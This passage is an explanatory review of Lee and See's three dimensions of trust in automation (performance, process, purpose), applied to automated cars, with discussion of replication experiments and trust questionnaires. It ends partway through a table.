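# Performance, process and purpose: Lee and See's three dimensions of trust in automation, applied to automated vehicles

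## What is trust in automation, and how does it differ from using the automation?

Trust in automation is a topic in human factors research, which studies how people work with machines. Researchers ask why people hand a task to a machine, why they take it back, and whether they are right to do so. With automated cars, the question of trust arises for people outside the car as well as inside it. Suppose an automated car brakes hard on a clear road for no visible reason. The user is sitting in the car, and the following driver, in an ordinary car behind it, has to brake too. The event may affect both what each person believes about the automated car and what each person does.

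Much of the research starts from the definition in *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of work from psychology, sociology and engineering. The review defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual faces uncertainty and is vulnerable, meaning they have something to lose if the agent fails. The agent may be a machine or a person acting on the individual's behalf. Lee and See added that trust plays no role when a person does not depend on the agent for anything.

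The user easily fits this definition because she wants to arrive safely, the car is driving, and she cannot be sure how it will behave. The definition fits the driver behind less well. He depends on the automated car not to stop without cause, but it does nothing on his behalf. Applying the definition to him extends it beyond the cases Lee and See had in mind.

### From belief to behaviour

Earlier writers had used "trust" to mean several things. Some meant an expectation about how another party will behave. Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, in a much-cited 1995 article on organisations, meant a willingness to be vulnerable to that party. Others meant the vulnerable position a person is in after acting on that willingness.

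Lee and See sorted these meanings with a scheme from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. In the braking car, the steps might run as follows:

- **Belief.** The user has felt the car brake for nothing, and a friend has told her that his does the same. Beliefs of this kind concern what the automation does, how it works or why someone built it, which are the three dimensions of performance, process and purpose.
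- **Attitude.** She feels uneasy about leaving the driving to the car. This is her trust, now lower than before. An attitude in this scheme is partly a feeling, an emotional evaluation of the beliefs.
- **Intention.** She decides to switch the automation off before the next busy junction.
- **Behaviour.** She switches it off, or she fails to. Letting the automation act is reliance.

Trust is therefore two steps away from reliance, and other factors can intervene at each step. A researcher who infers trust directly from behaviour will mistake the effects of those factors for trust.

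Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) argued in *Trust Us* that the two most-cited definitions of trust conflict less than they seem to, because what Mayer and his co-authors called trust is roughly what Lee and See called an intention. Their example is a driver who says she trusts her navigation system to find the best route in rush hour but then stays on her usual road. Neither her words nor her driving is false, because her words express an attitude and her driving expresses an intention.

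Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) raised a more substantial objection in *Trust in automated vehicles*. They pointed out that the chain leaves out a person's belief that she has control over what she is doing, which Ajzen's later work treats as a separate influence on behaviour. In a car, they took this to include the driver's expectation that she can regain control if she needs to. In the braking example, two users may trust the car equally little, but the one who feels sure of catching its mistakes may still leave the automation on.

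### What relying on a car involves

Lee and See treated reliance as a matter of switching automation on or off, though they acknowledged that it usually comes in degrees. In a car, the form reliance takes depends on how much work the automation leaves to the human. Adaptive cruise control, for example, adjusts the car's speed to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver still steers and watches the road.

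For more extensive automation, researchers use the levels that SAE International (2021), an engineering standards body, sets out on a scale from 0 to 5. Three of them matter here, and the simplest way to tell them apart is by what the human must do:

| Level | What the automation does | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers, and also brakes and accelerates | Supervise constantly and step in whenever safety requires it |
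| 3 | Drives, under limited conditions | Drive when the system requests it |
| 4 | Drives, under limited conditions | Nothing; the system does not require the human to take over |

A takeover is the moment when the human resumes control, either at the system's request or by choice. At Level 3, she may watch a film until then. Doing so at Level 2 would be dangerous because, as Walker and colleagues explained, the human is formally still driving and bears full responsibility, even while the system steers and brakes. Since sensible reliance at one level can be reckless at another, a study of reliance is hard to interpret without knowing the level.

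### Trusting without using, and using without trusting

People may leave automation off even when they trust it. Lee and See described operators who trust a system and intend to use it but don't have time to engage it, and others for whom setting it up takes more effort than it saves. A driver two minutes from her exit, for example, may not bother with a system she trusts completely. A high workload can also lead people to use automation they doubt, as when a driver leaves it on while handling a difficult phone call.

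Self-confidence also affects whether people rely on automation, because the alternative is relying on themselves. In experiments that Lee and See reviewed, operators tended to choose manual control when they had high self-confidence and low trust in the system, and automatic control when their self-confidence was low. Errors by a navigation aid reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. In another experiment, the automation was modelled on participants' own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did, yet they had more confidence in themselves.

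Perceived risk is less straightforward because researchers use the term in two ways. Wisniewski and colleagues used it for what a person expects to gain or lose without the machine's help. In this sense, a driver who doubts her eyesight in fog has a reason to hand over control to a car she only half trusts. Other researchers use it for the danger of the whole situation, which seems to make people less willing to use the automation.

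Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, had 40 people use Level 3 automation in a driving simulator on the same 33 km of motorway under different conditions. On the first experimental drive, the weather was sunny and the system worked well. On the second, there was heavy rain and poor visibility, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and participants believed that half their payment depended on how the drive went. Average trust fell from 5.72 to 3.77 on a seven-point scale. Manual takeovers rose from 1.32 to 3.32 per drive, and the share of time people spent looking at a video instead of the driving fell from about 42 to 27 percent.

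Trust and reliance moved together here, as one would expect from the chain. However, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of risk, because the swerves also changed how well the automation drove. In addition, everyone completed the low-risk drive first. Ebinger and colleagues argued that this order should have worked against their result, because people tend to trust automation more as they use it.

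The people who trust automation most are not necessarily the ones who rely on it most, even when trust and reliance shift together on average. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that had measured both and found that the correlation across people was quite low. They also found that, in experiments that varied the automation's reliability, greater reliability raised people's trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence, their term for relying on the automation.

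People's use of automation can also change while their reported trust stays the same. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (2024), an automated adviser became more reliable for one group and less reliable for another. Reported trust did not change in either group, but people used the advice more when it improved and less when it got worse. Participants had to answer once before they saw the advice and again afterwards, which may have altered how they judged it, and taking advice is very different from sitting in a moving car. Still, a questionnaire alone would have missed the change in behaviour. How people rate an automated car is weak evidence of how they will act in or around it, and vice versa.

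### When trust fits the machine

Whether trust should drop after the sudden braking depends on how well the car drives. Lee and See used "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis, calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust lies above it, and distrust lies below it.

Misuse and disuse are the corresponding failures of behaviour. In the 1997 article that gave the field these terms, Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as overreliance on automation and disuse as neglect or underuse of it. They noted that false alarms commonly cause disuse. A car that brakes for no reason has in effect acted on a false alarm, so its user is more likely to underuse the automation than to rely on it too much.

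Lee and See gave examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Overtrust tends to produce misuse, and distrust tends to produce disuse, but neither link is certain. Wisniewski and colleagues described a person who judges a navigation system's abilities correctly but follows it when she should not, because she underrates her own abilities. Calibrating her trust in the system better would not help her. Lee and See concluded that designers should aim for appropriate trust, not simply more trust. The consequences of inappropriate trust vary with the level of automation. Walker and colleagues judged overtrust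 to be a serious safety problem at the lower levels, where a human must catch the errors. At the higher levels, they expected the main problem to be people not using a capable system, which they considered less serious.

Calibration describes how well trust matches capability overall. Lee and See added further terms for how finely trust responds to differences in capability:

- **Resolution** is how precisely trust separates better automation from worse. Suppose one car brakes without cause every day and another does so once a year. A driver who trusts the two almost equally has poor resolution.
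- **Functional specificity** is how far trust attaches to particular functions. A user with high functional specificity may stop trusting the car's braking and go on trusting it to stay in lane. With low specificity, one bad stop would count against the whole car.
- **Temporal specificity** is how closely trust follows changes in capability over time and between situations. A driver shows it if she trusts adaptive cruise control less when heavy rain starts to interfere with its sensors, and trusts it again once the rain has cleared.

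Some evidence suggests that people's trust can be functionally specific. In process-control experiments that Lee and See cited, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. Temporal specificity is harder to assess because, as Walker and colleagues observed, researchers have not agreed on where one situation ends and the next begins from a driver's point of view.

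Experience does not guarantee calibration either. Walker and colleagues described an on-road study in which 15 people used adaptive cruise control for the first time, driving the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. They had read about the system's limitations in the owner's manual, but drivers tend to forget limitations they never meet on the road. Trust can therefore level off while the driver's understanding of the system becomes less complete. For this reason, Walker and colleagues argued for measuring experience by the range of situations a driver has met rather than by distance or hours.

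### The driver behind

The driver of the following car has no automation to switch off, but he can change lanes, overtake or adjust his distance. Distance is the easiest of these to measure. Researchers usually express it as time headway, the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the follower's speed. A driver 30 m behind another car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) has a time headway of 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5 seconds. At 30 m/s, the same distance is a headway of one second.

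Some studies measure the distance from the front of one car to the front of the next, which includes the length of the car ahead. Others measure only the empty road between the bumpers and call the result a time gap. If the 30 m is measured from front to front and the leading car is 4.5 m long, the empty road is 25.5 m and the time gap is just under 1.3 seconds. Two studies could therefore report figures 0.2 seconds apart for identical driving.

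Time headway is a behaviour, so it can depend on things other than trust, just as reliance inside the car can. A 2026 survey of traffic simulation treats a short headway behind an automated car as a result of trust, but a driver who is late for work may follow closely behind a car he does not trust.

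## What do performance, process and purpose mean?

If the driver behind follows the automated car closely because he trusts it, he must have some grounds for that trust. Lee and See sorted the possible grounds into performance, process and purpose. Each is a kind of information that a person may have, lack or get wrong.

### A car brakes for a cyclist

Suppose an automated car is driving along a city street at 50 km/h when a cyclist ahead swings out to pass a parked van. The car slows to 20 km/h, stays behind her until she moves back in, then speeds up again. A user is in the car, and another driver is following it.

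Performance covers the automation's current and past operation, including its reliability, predictability and ability. Here, it includes the car slowing in time and how it responded when cyclists got in its way before. Lee and See judged performance against the user's goals. A hard stop half a metre short of the cyclist would satisfy a user who only wants to avoid a collision, but not one who also wants a comfortable ride. Performance is also specific to a task, so a long record of stopping for cyclists is weak evidence about how the car will merge onto a motorway.

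Process concerns the automation's algorithms, and whether they suit the situation and can achieve the person's goals. One car's software might recognise the cyclist, detect the van and predict that she is about to swing out. Another's might brake for anything that enters its lane. Both cars could make the same stop, but the second might not stop in time if the cyclist swung out later. Lee and See expected people to trust automation if they can understand its algorithms and the algorithms seem capable of doing the job. A system may meet only one of these conditions. A rule to brake for every object is easy to understand but may be a bad rule, and the best software may be impossible for users to understand.

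Lee and See defined purpose as the degree to which people are using the automation as its designers intended. If the designers meant the car only for motorways, one good stop on a city street gives the user little reason to rely on it there. Lee and See also wrote that purpose reflects "the perception that the trustee has a positive orientation toward the trustor", which depends on whom the designers wanted to protect. That could be the user, the cyclist, the driver behind or all of them. So a car can be on the kind of street its designers intended even if they gave little thought to the people driving behind it.

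The following driver knows much less than the user about all of this. He can watch the car's speed and brake lights, but he has no manual for it and may not know who made it. Even his information about performance may be misleading. If the automated car blocks his view of the cyclist, it seems to him to slow down for no reason.

### Where the dimensions come from

The scheme began as an account of trust between people. In 1983, the sociologist Bernard Barber divided trust into three expectations: that the natural and moral order will persist, that others will be competent in their roles (as a patient expects of a surgeon), and that those with a duty of care will put other people's interests before their own.

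Two years later, John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna described how trust changes as a close relationship matures. At first trust rests on predictability, the partner's consistent behaviour. Later it rests on dependability, a judgement about the partner's character rather than particular acts. Finally it rests on faith, a confidence about the future that goes beyond the evidence.

Bonnie Muir applied both schemes to machines in articles from 1987 and 1994. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, explained how Muir combined them in a table, with Barber's expectations as the rows and the stages of a relationship as the columns. (Jieun Lee is not the John D. Lee of Lee and See.) In the row for competence, a person first finds the machine's behaviour predictable, then comes to think of it as dependable by nature, and finally expects it to stay dependable.

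Shoshana Zuboff found a similar progression in a 1988 study of operators whose workplaces were introducing computers. The operators' trust depended first on trial and error, then on understanding the technology, and finally on a leap of faith. In 1992, John D. Lee and Neville Moray drew on Muir's framework to propose performance, process and purpose as general bases of trust in automation. Their proposal accompanied an experiment on a simulated pasteurisation plant.

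Research on organisations produced a parallel scheme. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) reviewed the qualities that make someone trustworthy and reduced them to ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a company may trust an analyst with its figures but not with an important customer. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting person accepts. Someone who consistently pursues profit at all costs has principles, but most people would not call that integrity. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the trusting person for reasons other than one's own profit. Mayer and his co-authors noted in a footnote that Aristotle had listed much the same qualities in a persuasive speaker: intelligence, character and goodwill.

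Lee and See matched these older terms to their own dimensions as follows:

| Work | Performance | Process | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barber | Competence | Persistence of the natural and moral order | Duty to put others' interests first |
| Rempel, Holmes and Zanna | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
| Zuboff | Trial-and-error experience | Understanding | Leap of faith |
| Mayer and colleagues | Ability | Integrity | Benevolence |

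Some of these matches are loose. For instance, an expectation that the laws of nature will keep holding is hardly information about how a particular machine works. Lee and See found no counterpart for process in five of the 14 works in their full comparison, more than for either other dimension. Morton Deutsch, for example, wrote in 1960 only of ability and intentions. The border between performance and process also shifts. Lee and See define performance to include predictability, but in their comparison they list one earlier author's "predictability" under process.

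Another difficulty is that predictable behaviour is a reason for trust only when it is also helpful. Mayer and colleagues gave the example of a boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news. His staff can predict this, so they don't risk telling him. Similarly, a driver may learn that a certain model of automated car brakes hard whenever a pedestrian stands near the kerb. Because he can predict this, he keeps a longer gap behind it.

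### Inferring one dimension from another

Lee and See called the dimensions levels of "attributional abstraction". An attribution explains behaviour by something about the person or thing that produced it. Performance is the least abstract level because people can observe it directly. They usually have to infer the process behind it, and purpose is even further from what they can observe.

People can reason from the concrete level to the abstract ones. A user who has felt the car slow early for several cyclists may conclude that its software predicts where they will go. If she then learns that the software leaves more room for cyclists than for cars, she may conclude that its designers cared about people who are easily hurt. People can also reason in the other direction. Someone who knows only that the car is meant for city streets can infer that it must have a way of detecting cyclists,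 and from this that it will probably stop for the one ahead. She may therefore trust the car before she has seen it do anything.

Two results in Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996) suggest that people look beyond performance to what produces it. Operators in a simulated plant trusted the automation less after any sign of incompetence, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. If they had cared only about results, a harmless error would not have lowered their trust. Distrust of one function of a component also spread to another function of the same component. This fits the idea that operators took an error as evidence about a mechanism that both functions shared, although they may simply have formed a general dislike of the component.

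Jieun Lee found that average trust in a simulated pump was about 75 on a 100-point scale when its display showed randomly wrong values, compared with 83 when the display was accurate. The faulty display had no significant effect on how well participants ran the plant.

Lee and See expected trust to suffer when one of these inferences conflicts with what the person observes, which they called poor correspondence. For example, a user may believe that the software predicts where cyclists will go, but then the car brakes late for one who has been in plain view for ten seconds. They also expected trust to suffer when the levels conflict with each other, which they called poor coherence, as when a manufacturer advertises its concern for cyclists but its cars leave them only half a metre of space when passing.

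Lee and See's evidence that poor coherence harms trust came from workplaces. In a 1978 study, John Gabarro found that trust is particularly damaged when managers' actions don't match the intentions they convey. Other organisational research suggested that enforcing procedures to demonstrate reliability may not help if people are mainly concerned about values. By analogy, a manufacturer's braking statistics might do little to reassure a cyclist who thinks the company puts its passengers' safety ahead of other road users'.

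Lee and See also argued that trust is more stable when it has several bases than when it has only one, and that trust based on an understanding of motives is less fragile than trust based only on reliable performance. If a person knows only a car's record, a bad stop weakens her only basis for trusting it. If she also knows that low sun can dazzle its cameras, she can treat a bad stop at sunset as an exception and still trust the car at noon.

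If this argument applies to automated cars, the trust of a driver following one should be more volatile than that of the car's user, because the following driver may have seen only a few minutes of its driving. Lee and See did not test this prediction. Their argument rests mainly on studies of people trusting other people, and they offered it as a possible explanation of why trust in automation sometimes appears robust and at other times fragile.

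Stable trust can be poorly calibrated. A user who has an explanation for every bad stop may keep trusting a car that has a fault. Lee and See noted that people may monitor automation less when they trust it highly, so their trust can keep growing even if faults occasionally occur.

### Reasoning, comparing and feeling

Lee and See distinguished three ways people take in information about automation: analytic, analogical and affective. These do not correspond one to one with performance, process and purpose. For example, a person can learn about a car's purpose by studying the manual, recognising the brand or feeling looked after in it.

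Forming trust analytically means reasoning from evidence. A user might count how often the car has braked late in forty rides and weigh the danger against the time she gains by not driving. Lee and See considered this a useful account of how much trust a person ought to have, but thought it probably overstates how much people calculate, since even experts seldom compare all their options.

Analogical judgement takes less effort. A person assigns the automation to a category and trusts it as much as she trusts that category. For example, people trust engineers they don't know because of the training and regulation behind the role. Someone might similarly trust an automated car because a regulator has approved it. Analogical judgement can also draw on reputation and gossip. People tend to respond more slowly to warnings when some are false alarms, but a 1995 experiment found that gossip that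 understated the rate of false alarms could counteract this effect.

Trust of this kind can collapse when something abnormal happens, because the category only covers normal operation. Lee and See cited an experiment in which trust declined substantially after the researchers removed a binding contract that defined people's roles. A driver who trusts automated cars as a class, because he has heard that they always keep to the rules, may similarly lose trust the first time one he is following stops in the middle of a junction.

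In the affective way, a person responds emotionally when the automation confirms or violates an expectation. Lee and See thought this the most important way, and held that feeling influences reasoning more than the reverse. They quoted an operator in Zuboff's study who used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of the fire. He felt uncomfortable once computers had separated him from the boiler's sights and smells. A car's user still has cues of this kind. She feels the braking before she can explain it, while the driver behind sees only the brake lights.

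Lee and See's other evidence for the role of emotion came from gambling experiments. Healthy participants began to sweat slightly before making risky choices, and started to avoid those choices before they could say which ones were risky. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex could reason normally but lacked these emotional responses, and made much worse choices. The experiments are good evidence that emotion guides decisions under risk, but none involved trusting a machine, so the claim that feeling dominates trust in automation is an extrapolation.

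### Which dimension comes first?

Muir expected trust in machines to develop like trust between partners, from predictability to dependability to faith. In Lee and See's terms, performance would come first and purpose last. Muir and Moray tested this in their pasteurisation experiments and found the reverse. Faith best predicted operators' overall trust at first, then dependability, and finally predictability.

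Lee and See resolved the contradiction by arguing that trust depends on whatever information a person has at the time, so the dimensions are not stages. Muir and Moray's operators had received a written description of the automation's purpose before they had much experience of it, so they had a basis for trusting its purpose before they had one for trusting its performance. In another study, people thought that a television set dedicated to news provided better content than a general-purpose set. Lee and See took this as a sign that a clear purpose can inspire trust by itself. They also pointed to temporary work groups, whose members must trust one another immediately and have no time for trust to develop in stages.

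If they are right, the user in the cyclist example may start with purpose and the following driver with performance. The user has probably read or heard what the car is for before her first ride. The following driver sees the car's behaviour first and may never learn anything else about it.

The weakness of this account is that it can fit any order after the fact, because whichever dimension matters first, one can suppose that people had more information about it. This makes later experiments useful, since some checked whether faith comes first and one varied the information people received.

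#### The pasteurisation plant again

Jieun Lee reprogrammed the simulated plant and repeated Muir and Moray's procedure with 12 male students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan. The participants had to pump raw milk through a heater so that it came out between 70 and 85 °C. Milk that was too cool went round again, and milk that was too hot burned and was wasted. They could set the pump themselves or leave it to an automatic controller. After at least eight training sessions, each participant ran nine versions of the plant, in which the pump and its display could each be accurate, wrong by a constant 10 percent or randomly wrong.

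Participants repeatedly rated the pump's predictability and dependability, their faith in it and their overall trust in it. Three of them let the milk vat run empty and crashed the plant, which left nine for the analysis. The table below gives the percentage of the variation in overall trust that each rating, taken alone, accounted for:

| When participants gave the ratings | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
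|---|---|---|---|
| After first using the automatic pump | 42 | 90 | 45 |
| After the first training session | 83 | 92 | 69 |
| After the last training session | 42 | 86 | 26 |
| After running the accurate plant | 69 | 90 | 52 |

Dependability was the best predictor every time, contrary to both Muir's expectation and the 1996 result. In the journal article *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) reported the same failure to replicate.

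Muir and Moray's participants had been graduate students with a background in engineering or process control, so Jieun Lee ran the experiment again with 12 engineering undergraduates, ten of whom completed it without a crash. Dependability was the best predictor at three of the four points, accounting for between 71 and 86 percent of the variation. After the last training session, however, faith accounted for 72 percent and dependability for only 24. *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes two such experiments, the second with engineering students. In both, dependability was the best predictor at first, and predictability and faith became important later. These results give some support to the finding about dependability, but they are not independent, because Jieun Lee is an author of both articles and the analysis of the engineering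 students in her thesis draws partly on Long and colleagues' published work.

The new plant also differed from the old one because Jieun Lee had to reconstruct some settings from the published description. Her default pump rate of 20 litres per second may have been too low, since an illustration in the original article showed 80. Some participants could not identify the errors she had built in. Her participants left the pump on automatic about 64 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent in 1996. She suggested that people had grown used to automation over three decades, or that students who found the task hard had left it to the automation because they lacked confidence in themselves.

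#### What the ratings can show

These experiments do not show that process matters most, even though Lee and See matched dependability to process. The dependability question asked how far participants could count on the pump to do its job, which is close to asking whether they trusted it. The faith question asked them to predict whether the pump would cope with other conditions, which has little to do with what the designers intended.

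Participants also answered a question that was closer to purpose, about what Barber and Muir called responsibility. They judged whether the pump performed the task it was designed to do. In the experiment with nine students, the answers predicted overall trust better than ratings of competence did in eight of the nine versions of the plant. But the question also covered whether the pump kept up the volume of milk, so it measured performance as well.

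The predictability and dependability ratings were also so closely related at two of the four points that the analysis could not properly separate them. When Jieun Lee left dependability out, predictability and faith together accounted for 84 percent of the variation in trust after the first training session. With nine or ten participants, a small difference between a few people could determine which rating was most strongly related to trust.

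The method has a more basic problem, which also applies to the 1996 result. It identifies the rating that best distinguishes people with high trust from people with low trust, but their trust may be based on something else. If everyone begins with the same complete faith in a machine, for example, their trust depends on faith, but faith cannot predict who trusts the machine more because it does not vary between them.

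#### Varying the information

Jieun Lee's driving experiment tests Lee and See's account more directly. She had 56 drivers use Level 2 automation in a simulator. Half first read a detailed description of the system, and the other half read a more general one. If trust depends on the available information, we might expect the two groups to base their trust on different dimensions.

The groups hardly differed, and the detailed description neither raised nor lowered average trust. Dependability was the best predictor in both groups after they had read the description, accounting for 76 percent of the variation in the detailed group and 72 percent in the general group. It was also the best predictor after each of the four main drives. The one exception came after the practice drive, when faith was the best predictor in the general group, at 85 percent.

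This counts somewhat against Lee and See, but the test was weak because the descriptions differed in how much they told drivers. To test the account properly, researchers would have to tell one group only what the car is for and another only how it works, and see whether the two groups' trust responds differently to the same mistake. The experiments so far give good reason to doubt any fixed order, because Muir's predicted sequence has failed in all of them and the opposite sequence found in 1996 has not reappeared.

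### Purpose without intentions

Lee and See saw machines' lack of intentions as the greatest difficulty in moving from trust in people to trust in machines. Loyalty, benevolence and shared values are central to trust between people, and all of them require intentions. Lee and See replied that designers have intentions, and that a machine embodies them because its designers made it for a purpose. They added that people may attribute motives to machines anyway, especially to sophisticated ones with human characteristics such as speech.

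The reply works for purpose in the narrower sense, because the user does not have to imagine that the car means well. Whether the designers meant the car for city streets is a factual question about the designers, and the answer may be in the owner's manual.

It works less well for benevolence. Mayer and colleagues' example is a mentor who helps a protégé without obligation or outside reward. A carmaker sells its cars for profit, and the engineers who wrote the braking software have never met the user, the cyclist or the driver behind. There may also be no single "designers' intention". Within one company, some people may want the car to brake early for safety, others may want a smoother ride that will sell, and the lawyers may want whatever the regulations require.

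Good intentions also give us less reason to trust a machine than a person, because knowing a designer's intentions supports trust mainly in the situations the designer planned for. We trust a friend in a situation neither of us foresaw because she will still want to help and will look for a way. This is why the faith that Rempel, Holmes and Zanna describe goes beyond the evidence. The car's designers may want to protect every cyclist, but if none of them thought of a cyclist towing a trailer, their good intentions won't make the car stop for one.

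In a 2000 experiment by Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues, participants ran a pasteurisation plant and could hand over the pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. In reality, the same controller ran the pump in both cases. Participants who thought others saw them as untrustworthy were more likely to delegate to the supposed human, but no more likely to delegate to the machine. Lee and See related this to a lack of symmetry in trust between people and machines. Another person may notice whether we trust them and behave better to keep that trust, but a machine does neither.

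When performance declined, however, trust fell quickly in both cases. People can evidently lose trust in a machine much as they lose it in a person, even if they do not think the machine has intentions. This gives some support to the idea that performance affects trust in people and machines similarly, but it does not show how much purpose contributes.

The driver behind the automated car may not know it is automated unless it is visibly marked. If it then brakes for a cyclist he cannot see, he may attribute the stop to a nervous or inconsiderate human driver and judge that person's intentions, even though no person decided to brake.

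## Can the three dimensions be measured separately?

When a user says that she no longer trusts her automated car, she may doubt how well it drives, how its software makes decisions or what its makers intended. Researchers usually try to tell these doubts apart by asking people to rate statements about the automation. But three sets of ratings do not prove that people have three distinct attitudes, because a user who simply dislikes the car may give it low marks for everything.

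Ratings can support the distinction in two ways. If process is a separate dimension, a person's answers to several questions about process should agree more closely with each other than with her answers about performance. Different events should also affect different ratings. A week of late braking should mainly lower the performance ratings, while news of a software flaw should mainly lower the process ratings. Evidence from events is more convincing, since answers can agree merely because the questions use similar words.

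### Performance and faults in the pasteurisation plant

Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment provided some evidence from events. Participants rated their trust in a simulated pasteurisation plant on three scales, one for each dimension. According to Lee and See, changes in the plant's performance explained more of the variation in the performance ratings than in the process or purpose ratings. The presence or absence of a fault had its greatest influence on the process ratings. (Lee and See's sentence about faults compares process "with the process or purpose dimensions", presumably a slip for performance or purpose.)

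A fault does not always reduce performance, because a person can sometimes make up for it. If a user notices her car drifting within its lane and steers it back each time, the journey goes well, but she has learned something worrying about how the car works.

This result is hard to explain if participants had only one attitude. The process ratings responded more strongly to faults than the performance ratings did. If both scales measured the same attitude and the performance scale was simply more precise, the performance ratings should have responded more strongly to faults as well as to changes in performance. The experiment provides little evidence about purpose, because neither a fault nor a change in performance altered what the plant was for.

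### Two questionnaires that barely agree

Later researchers built longer questionnaires. In 2000, Maria Madsen and Shirley Gregor asked experienced computer users what made them trust a system, and arrived at 25 statements in five groups. Chancey, Handley and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, adapted three of the groups and matched them to Lee and See's dimensions. The statements are of the following kind:

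| Dimension | Madsen and Gregor's name for the group | Typical statement, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Perceived reliability | The system responds in the same way under the same conditions |
| Process | Perceived understandability | It is easy to follow what the system does |
| Purpose | Faith | The system will cope with a hard problem, even if I have no particular reason to expect it to |

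Like the faith question in the pasteurisation experiments, the purpose statements do not ask why someone built the system.

Chancey and Handley's participants worked with an alarm that sometimes sounded falsely and sometimes missed real problems. False alarms lowered trust, and people with lower trust responded to the alarm less often. Trust did not explain how people behaved while the alarm was silent. Chancey also found that the effect on responses fitted a chain from performance through process to purpose. This is consistent with Lee and See's idea that people infer the more abstract dimensions from what they observe. However, the experiment varied the alarm's errors and the level of risk, not the three kinds of trust, so it cannot establish that one kind caused another.

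The most widely used alternative is a questionnaire that Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000, after asking people to describe trust and to judge how closely various words related to it. It has no connection to the three dimensions. Some of its 12 statements express trust, such as that the person is confident in the system, and others express distrust, such as that the system is deceptive. Researchers often reverse the distrust scores and combine all 12 into a single figure.

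Yamani, Long and colleagues, including Chancey, compared the two questionnaires in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024). They used ratings from 129 undergraduates who had each taken part in one of four experiments on a simple flight simulator. The students did a tracking task with a joystick while an imperfect alarm helped them monitor the aircraft's systems.

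Researchers use factor analysis to find groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together, and they treat each group as a sign of something unobserved, called a factor. In a confirmatory factor analysis, they specify the groups beforehand and check how well those groups reproduce the pattern in the ratings. Each statement gets a loading, which is near one if people's answers follow the factor closely and near zero if they don't.

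Yamani and colleagues needed a multilevel factor analysis because the students rated their trust more than once. Suppose a user rates a car's process at 6, 5 and 4 after three drives. Her average of 5 reflects how trusting she is compared with other people. The differences from that average (+1, 0 and −1) reflect how her trust changed from drive to drive. An ordinary factor analysis mixes the two. If some people trust all machines more than others do, their high ratings on every dimension can make the dimensions look alike, even if each person's ratings of the dimensions change independently of each other over time. A multilevel analysis estimates the factors separately for differences between people and changes within each person.

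As expected, the ratings separated into performance, process and purpose factors in the Chancey questionnaire, and into trust and distrust factors in Jian's. But the two questionnaires were only weakly related. Jian's trust factor predicted all three Chancey factors, with small to medium effects, while the distrust factor predicted none of them. Yamani and colleagues concluded that researchers who base their argument on Lee and See should not measure trust with Jian's questionnaire.

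The choice of questionnaire can change a study's result. In one of the four experiments, students with three tasks trusted the alarm more than students with two, according to Jian's questionnaire, but the Chancey questionnaire showed no difference. In another experiment, a heavier workload lowered trust on the Chancey questionnaire but not on Jian's.

Distrust was unrelated even to purpose, which is odd because Jian's statements about deception and suspicious intent are closer to the designers' motives than anything in the Chancey questionnaire. The faith statements may not measure beliefs about motives. Alternatively, the students may have had no reason to think a simple alarm was deceptive. People might well suspect deception in a car if its manufacturer wants to sell them a subscription.

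The alarm was also a poor test of process. Its failures were random, as Yamani and colleagues acknowledged, so there was no cause for the students to discover. By contrast, a driver whose car brakes for shadows can work out the cause and predict when the car will do it again.

Other recent work has examined Jian's questionnaire. The US Army Research Laboratory (2024) reanalysed older data on trust in machines, dividing the statements into two factors, trust and distrust. In an online experiment, 1,485 people observed trustworthy and untrustworthy versions of an automated vehicle and a chatbot, and their answers also suggested that trust and distrust are separate attitudes that can coexist. A user may be confident that her car will stay in lane and still be wary of it. These results make a single combined score hard to defend, but they don't show whether performance, process and purpose are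 distinct.

The *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the "Trust in Automated Systems Scale"* (2025) warns that researchers can easily invalidate a tested questionnaire by altering parts of it. Many researchers don't start from a tested measure. A separate review covered 44 articles on trust in automation, and 18 of them used measures that the researchers had defined themselves.

### Which dimension do drivers rate lowest?

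*Effects of Demographic Characteristics on Trust in Driving Automation* (Jieun Lee, Abe and colleagues, 2020) suggests that drivers' trust in automated driving is weakest on the purpose dimension. The study's 56 drivers, probably the same ones as in Jieun Lee's thesis, filled in a questionnaire after supervising Level 2 automation on four simulated motorway drives.

Most ratings on the three dimensions were 4 or 5 on a seven-point scale. Purpose scored significantly lower than process and performance, but the difference was small, with dimension accounting for only about 4 percent of the variation. Jieun Lee and colleagues suggested that drivers may need more information about what the automation is supposed to do.

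The wording of the questionnaire undermines this reading:

| Dimension | Examples of what drivers rated |
|---|---|
| Performance | Whether the automation improved their performance and let them finish tasks faster |
| Process | Whether they understood how it worked and whether it used appropriate methods |
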